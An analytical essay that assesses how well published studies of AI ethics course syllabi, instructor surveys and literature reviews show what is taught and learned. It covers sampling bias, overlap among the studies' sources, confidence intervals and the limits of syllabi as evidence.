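In the post *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, an instructor planned to add a discussion of pausing AI development, because students may otherwise conclude that catastrophe is inevitable. The instructor also recommends teaching the history of AI, including the old debate between rule-based systems and neural networks, so that the threat doesn't seem sudden. The instructor says most of the problems in the post haven't happened in class, so these changes are precautions.

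Tan and colleagues have more evidence about what students thought, but it is still limited. Of the 35 students in the Japanese course, 19 answered an anonymous survey at the end. Sixteen of them said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Sixteen were satisfied with the course overall. Since 16 students didn't respond, the share of the whole class that was satisfied could be anywhere from 46% to 91%. The researchers acknowledge that the survey may over-represent satisfied students, and they didn't test students' knowledge before and after the course.

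The students' comments were more useful for revising the syllabus. Some wanted coding, and others thought there were too many guest lectures. Tan and colleagues noticed that students with little background in machine learning struggled in the early weeks. For the next version, they are considering these changes:

- two or three introductory videos with a quiz, to help students with less background catch up
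- demonstrations of five to eight minutes, in which the instructor makes a model fail in front of the class
- fewer guest talks, which would leave time to work through one case in depth
- more structured discussion, so that quieter students find it easier to take part

They still don't plan to add programming labs. Most of the students who asked for more technical content seemed to want short demonstrations, and the course is meant for people from a mix of backgrounds. One group went further on its own, and its project became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference.

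## How far can the findings be trusted?

The syllabus studies are good evidence that bias and privacy are common subjects in AI ethics courses, because instructor surveys and literature reviews found the same. Their exact percentages are much less reliable, because several of the best-known studies used the same volunteer-built list and none drew a random sample of AI ethics courses. Syllabi also can't show what students learned.

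### Who is missing from the collections?

Instructors who keep their syllabi private are missing from every collection. Javed and colleagues found that many universities keep syllabi on teaching platforms such as Canvas and Blackboard, where outsiders can't read them. They also suspect that law teachers don't add their courses to the crowdsourced list because they see law and ethics as separate subjects. Their guess that the list mostly attracts science and engineering teachers is less convincing, since humanities departments ran 52 of their 116 North American courses and computer science departments ran 43.

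The samples are also heavily American. In Javed and colleagues' sample, 70% of the courses were from North America, even after they had searched specifically for courses elsewhere. Hooper used only universities in the top two US categories for research activity, so her sample has no small teaching colleges or foreign universities. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* compares themes across types of institution, but its category for historically Black institutions contains only one university.

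The missing syllabi leave a wide range of possible results. Fiesler and colleagues coded 115 of the 202 courses on the list and found law and policy in 66 (57%). The share for the whole list would be 33% (66/202) if none of the other 87 courses covered law and policy, and 76% (153/202) if all of them did. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but the coded syllabi alone can't rule them out. Courses that nobody added to the list increase the uncertainty.

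Two studies that used the same list of courses differ on how many syllabi were available. Raji and colleagues could read full syllabi for 84 of 254 courses. Javed and colleagues copied the list in January 2021, two months before the Raji paper came out, and kept 123 of 259 courses, even after dropping those unrelated to AI. Javed's team may have searched harder or accepted less detailed documents.

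### How many studies used the same list?

At least five studies took some or all of their courses from the crowdsourced list.

| Study | Sample | Courses from the crowdsourced list |
|---|---|---|
| Fiesler and colleagues | 115 syllabi | All |
| Garrett and colleagues, stand-alone courses | 31 courses | At least 15 |
| Raji and colleagues | 254 courses, 84 with full syllabi | All or nearly all |
| Javed and colleagues | 166 syllabi | 123 |
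| Hooper and Lunn | 45 syllabi | "A few" |

At least 15 of Garrett and colleagues' 31 stand-alone courses must have come from the list, though they don't give the exact number. Their other source was Saltz and colleagues' collection from top-ranked universities, which had 36 courses that mentioned ethics. Garrett and colleagues analysed 20 of those separately as technical courses, which leaves at most 16 stand-alone courses from the ranked universities.

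Because of this overlap, the five studies don't independently confirm one another when they agree. If the list happened to include unusually many courses about social media, every study that relied on it would find a lot of teaching about social media. Four matching results would then look like strong evidence, even though they came mostly from the same courses.

The research teams overlap too. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard wrote both of the 2020 studies, and Fiesler and Beard also co-wrote the study by Saltz and colleagues. Researchers who work together may share habits, such as what they count as bias, even when they study different syllabi.

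Hooper's 2026 study is more independent because she found her syllabi through Google. It may still share some courses with the others, since many syllabi on the list are public web pages that Google can find. Nine of her 24 syllabi date from 2023, so some could also be among the 45 in her earlier study with Lunn.

### How precise is the 87% figure for bias?

Garrett and colleagues studied only 31 syllabi, so their percentages would be imprecise even if the sample were random. A 95% confidence interval is a standard way to express this imprecision. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

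The Wilson interval suits small samples. If p is the share in the sample, n is the number of syllabi and z is 1.96, then:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Bias appeared in 27 of the 31 syllabi, a proportion of 0.871. The centre of the interval is (0.871 + 0.062) / 1.124 = 0.830, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.00363 + 0.00100) / 1.124 = 0.119. The interval runs from about 71% to 95%.

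| Topic | Syllabi | Share of 31 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 27 | 87% | 71% to 95% |
| Automation and robots | 22 | 71% | 53% to 84% |
| Law and policy | 17 | 55% | 38% to 71% |
| Privacy | 10 | 32% | 19% to 50% |
| Future of AI | 8 | 26% | 14% to 43% |

For the future of AI, anything from about one course in seven to more than two in five would be compatible with the data.

Bias ranks first, but its lead over automation could be due to chance. To test this, we compare only the courses that cover one topic but not the other. Bias appeared in five more syllabi than automation did, so the clearest possible result would be five courses with only bias and none with only automation. Even a split that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the two topics were equally common. Bias's lead over law is less likely to be due to chance. Even if the courses overlapped in the way least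 favourable to bias, chance would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time.

All these calculations assume that the 31 courses are a random sample, which they aren't. The interval allows for luck in drawing the sample, but not for differences between instructors who share their syllabi and those who don't. Suppose courses that cover bias are twice as likely to be in the sample as courses that don't. A true share of 77% would then produce a sample share of about 87%.

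A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem. With 3,100 syllabi collected in the same way, the interval would narrow to about 86% to 88%, which excludes the true figure of 77%.

The calculation also assumes that each course was selected independently, but the 31 courses came from only 22 universities. Colleagues may copy each other's syllabi, which would make the real uncertainty larger. On the other hand, if the country had only about 50 such courses at the time, 31 would be most of them, and the sampling error would be smaller than the intervals indicate.

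### Why is bias at 87% in one study and 18% in another?

Mittal and colleagues' 18% figure is for the 75 Indian courses with some AI ethics content. The two studies looked at very different kinds of course, so their results don't show that Indian instructors care much less about bias than American ones do.

The American courses were entirely about ethics, while 60% of the courses in the Indian sample gave AI ethics a single session. If every ethics session in both countries had an 18% chance of being about bias, a course with one session would have an 18% chance of covering it. A course with ten sessions on independently chosen topics would have a 1 − 0.82¹⁰ chance, or about 86%, which is almost exactly the American figure.

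This is only an illustration, since some of the Indian courses had more than one session and instructors don't choose topics at random. But it shows that course length could explain most of the gap without any difference between the countries.

The two studies also coded the syllabi differently. Garrett and colleagues counted discrimination and inequality as bias, whereas Mittal and colleagues had a separate theme for justice and effects on society. The two sets of syllabi were also about six years apart.

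A fairer comparison would use technical courses from both countries. Garrett and colleagues say that bias was the most common topic in their 20 American technical courses, but they give no percentage. Until someone applies the same codebook to both sets, we can't tell from the figures how much the countries differ.

### What does a syllabus leave out?

Instructors teach some topics without listing them, and a count can also depend on which part of the syllabus researchers read. *Technology Ethics in Action* examined ten computing ethics syllabi. Two had a class session on race, and four others only linked to supplementary readings on racist outcomes of algorithms. The share of courses that cover race is therefore 20% if only class sessions count, and 60% if supplementary readings count too.

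The essay concludes that most computing ethics classes are uncritical and support the status quo. The 60% figure makes that harder to accept, although a link is a poor substitute for a class because students can ignore it.

Omissions can also create false trends. Suppose 60% of courses discussed the environment in both 2019 and 2025. If a tenth of those courses listed it on their syllabi in 2019 and half did in 2025, the share of syllabi listing it would rise from 6% to 30% with no change in teaching. This could easily happen with a subject that has become fashionable.

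### How old are the syllabi?

Most of the best-known studies used syllabi from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Study | Date of the collection | What it can't reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Fiesler and colleagues | About November 2018 | AI courses created since then |
| Garrett and colleagues | 2019 or earlier | The boom in generative AI |
| Raji and colleagues | Early 2021 or earlier | The boom in generative AI |
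| Javed and colleagues | January 2021 | ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act of 2024 |
| Hooper and Lunn | 2024 or earlier | Courses since 2024 |
| Mittal and colleagues | June 2025 | Later changes to Indian courses |
| Hooper | Summer 2025, with syllabi from 2023 onwards | The 2025–26 academic year and later |

These are the latest possible dates, and individual syllabi can be several years older, since volunteers rarely remove old courses from the list.

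The age of the syllabi probably matters more for some findings than for others. A class on utilitarianism may change little in ten years, but we can't learn from a 2019 syllabus how instructors now teach about chatbots. Even Hooper's collection, the newest ethics collection with a known date, is more than a year old.

The number of technical courses has also grown. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, included a survey of leading universities. At those universities, the number of undergraduate courses that taught students to build or deploy practical AI models rose by 102.9% over four academic years, and the number of such graduate courses rose by 41.7%. If the new courses included ethics less often than the old ones, the 12% figure that Saltz and colleagues published in 2019 would soon have been too high.

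The survey has its own selection problem, because only 18 of the 73 universities replied. Departments that had expanded their AI teaching may have been more willing to answer.

### Do surveys and literature reviews agree with the syllabi?

Researchers have also studied AI ethics teaching by surveying instructors and reviewing published papers. Wiese and colleagues' systematic review, *AI ethics education* (2025), started from 2,668 records and kept 25 papers on actual teaching. The scoping review of the same name by Hillis and colleagues started from 50,766 and kept 43. The next table compares the reviews with the syllabi Garrett and colleagues studied and the survey of US computing educators by Barkhuff and colleagues.

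| Source | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 stand-alone AI ethics syllabi | 87% | 32% |
| Survey of computing ethics teachers | 70% | 64% |
| Scoping review of 43 publications | 63% | 35% |
| Systematic review of 25 papers | Second most common topic | Third most common topic |

The percentages differ a lot, as expected from such different sources, but bias ranks above privacy in all four. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two studies that both used the crowdsourced list.

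In Wiese and colleagues' review, only the risk that AI could cause harm came up more often than bias. Papers often used "risk" as a catch-all for many social concerns, sometimes without naming a specific harm. Syllabus researchers would probably have divided the same material among several categories. Wiese and colleagues also found little discussion of philosophy, which fits Garrett and colleagues' finding that only two of 31 syllabi mentioned traditional ethical theories.

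The sources disagree most about how often law is taught. It appeared in 55% of the syllabi Garrett and colleagues studied, but Hillis and colleagues found governance and regulation in only 9 of 43 publications (21%). The type of teaching probably explains much of this gap too, because 23 of those publications described ethics within technical courses, which leave less time for law.

The reviews aren't a fully independent check on the syllabus studies. Of the 25 papers Wiese and colleagues reviewed, seven were syllabus reviews, surveys or teacher interviews, apparently including Garrett and colleagues' study. Eleven of the 25 were about schoolchildren and ten were about university students. Over half of the studies came from the United States, and both reviews covered only work in English.

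Hillis and colleagues report in their abstract that they screened 50,766 records, but they read the titles and abstracts of only 9,441. A program ranked the records by likely relevance, and the team stopped after five consecutive batches of 100 had yielded few new papers. They acknowledge that they may have missed eligible studies among the other 41,325.

Like public syllabi, published papers have a selection problem. Instructors who try something new are more likely to write a paper about their teaching than those who give the same lecture every year. Wiese and colleagues point out that much teaching never appears in the literature, and recommend syllabus studies and surveys to cover it.

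Interviews can show why instructors teach as they do, which syllabi and tick-box surveys don't show well. But interview studies are usually small. Zhang and colleagues, for example, interviewed 14 instructors, which is too few to show how common a topic is.

### What do students learn?

Surveys of instructors and syllabi both describe teaching. To find out whether students learn anything, researchers have to test them or observe what they do, and few have done this well for AI ethics.

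In Hillis and colleagues' review, 28 of the 43 publications reported that students became more aware of ethical issues. The review lists 16 of those 28 as using a survey, an assignment or exam, or student interviews. Another four had students write reflections or journals, and the review lists none of these kinds of evidence for the remaining eight. The review gives the example of a 2023 paper that says students "will" understand the abilities and limits of AI systems, without testing whether they do.

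The learning outcomes in a syllabus have the same weakness, since they state what the instructor hopes will happen.

Researchers who measured results mostly relied on students' own accounts. Hillis and colleagues found no study that followed students over time. They also found few neutral or negative results, which may mean that reports of unsuccessful courses are less likely to be published.

Wiese and colleagues found similar problems in the 25 papers they reviewed. Only three stated explicit learning objectives, and a fifth of the papers described no assessment. In one project, students wrote stories about AI for three months and then scored higher on a test of AI literacy. The reviewers found this unsurprising, since most people would learn something about a subject in three months. A comparison group that studied AI in another way would have shown whether the stories helped.

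Better reasoning may not lead to better behaviour. Wiese and colleagues cite three experiments from 2011 in which people prompted to deliberate behaved less ethically. These results are a reason to measure what students do as well as how well they argue. The experiments weren't about AI courses, so they don't show that ethics teaching does harm.

These gaps also leave open whether stand-alone courses work better than ethics taught within technical courses. Hillis and colleagues found no study that directly compared the two in AI ethics. The closest study they found was of postgraduate business students, who rated the two approaches about equally. The students' comments suggested that separate courses helped more with theoretical reasoning and integrated ones with practical decisions. Counting how many universities use each approach doesn't show which works better.

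### Are syllabi still the best available evidence?

Javed and colleagues accept that a syllabus may not reflect what happens in class, but argue that syllabi are the best option for studying many courses systematically. They are probably right. Watching every class in 166 courses would be impractical, and instructors who answer surveys are also volunteers. A syllabus is at least a record from the time of the course, whereas a survey may depend on what a teacher remembers.

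Syllabi are also direct evidence of what instructors chose to announce, which matters in itself. Garrett and colleagues argue that listing ethics explicitly shows students that it is part of technical work. Researchers can study what instructors announce without knowing what they said in class.

The defence is weaker when researchers use syllabi to estimate how many courses teach a subject, but they could improve those estimates with little work. They could choose 40 courses at random from a collection, ask the instructors for their slides, and check how often the syllabi left out a topic that was taught. If 45% of syllabi listed privacy, and the check found that three-quarters of the courses that teach privacy list it, the better estimate would be 60%.

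To deal with volunteer bias as well, researchers would have to draw a random sample of universities and ask for each syllabus directly. Barkhuff and Zegura's random sample of 100 US programmes shows that such sampling is feasible. Getting the syllabi would be harder because some instructors would refuse, but researchers could at least report how many did.
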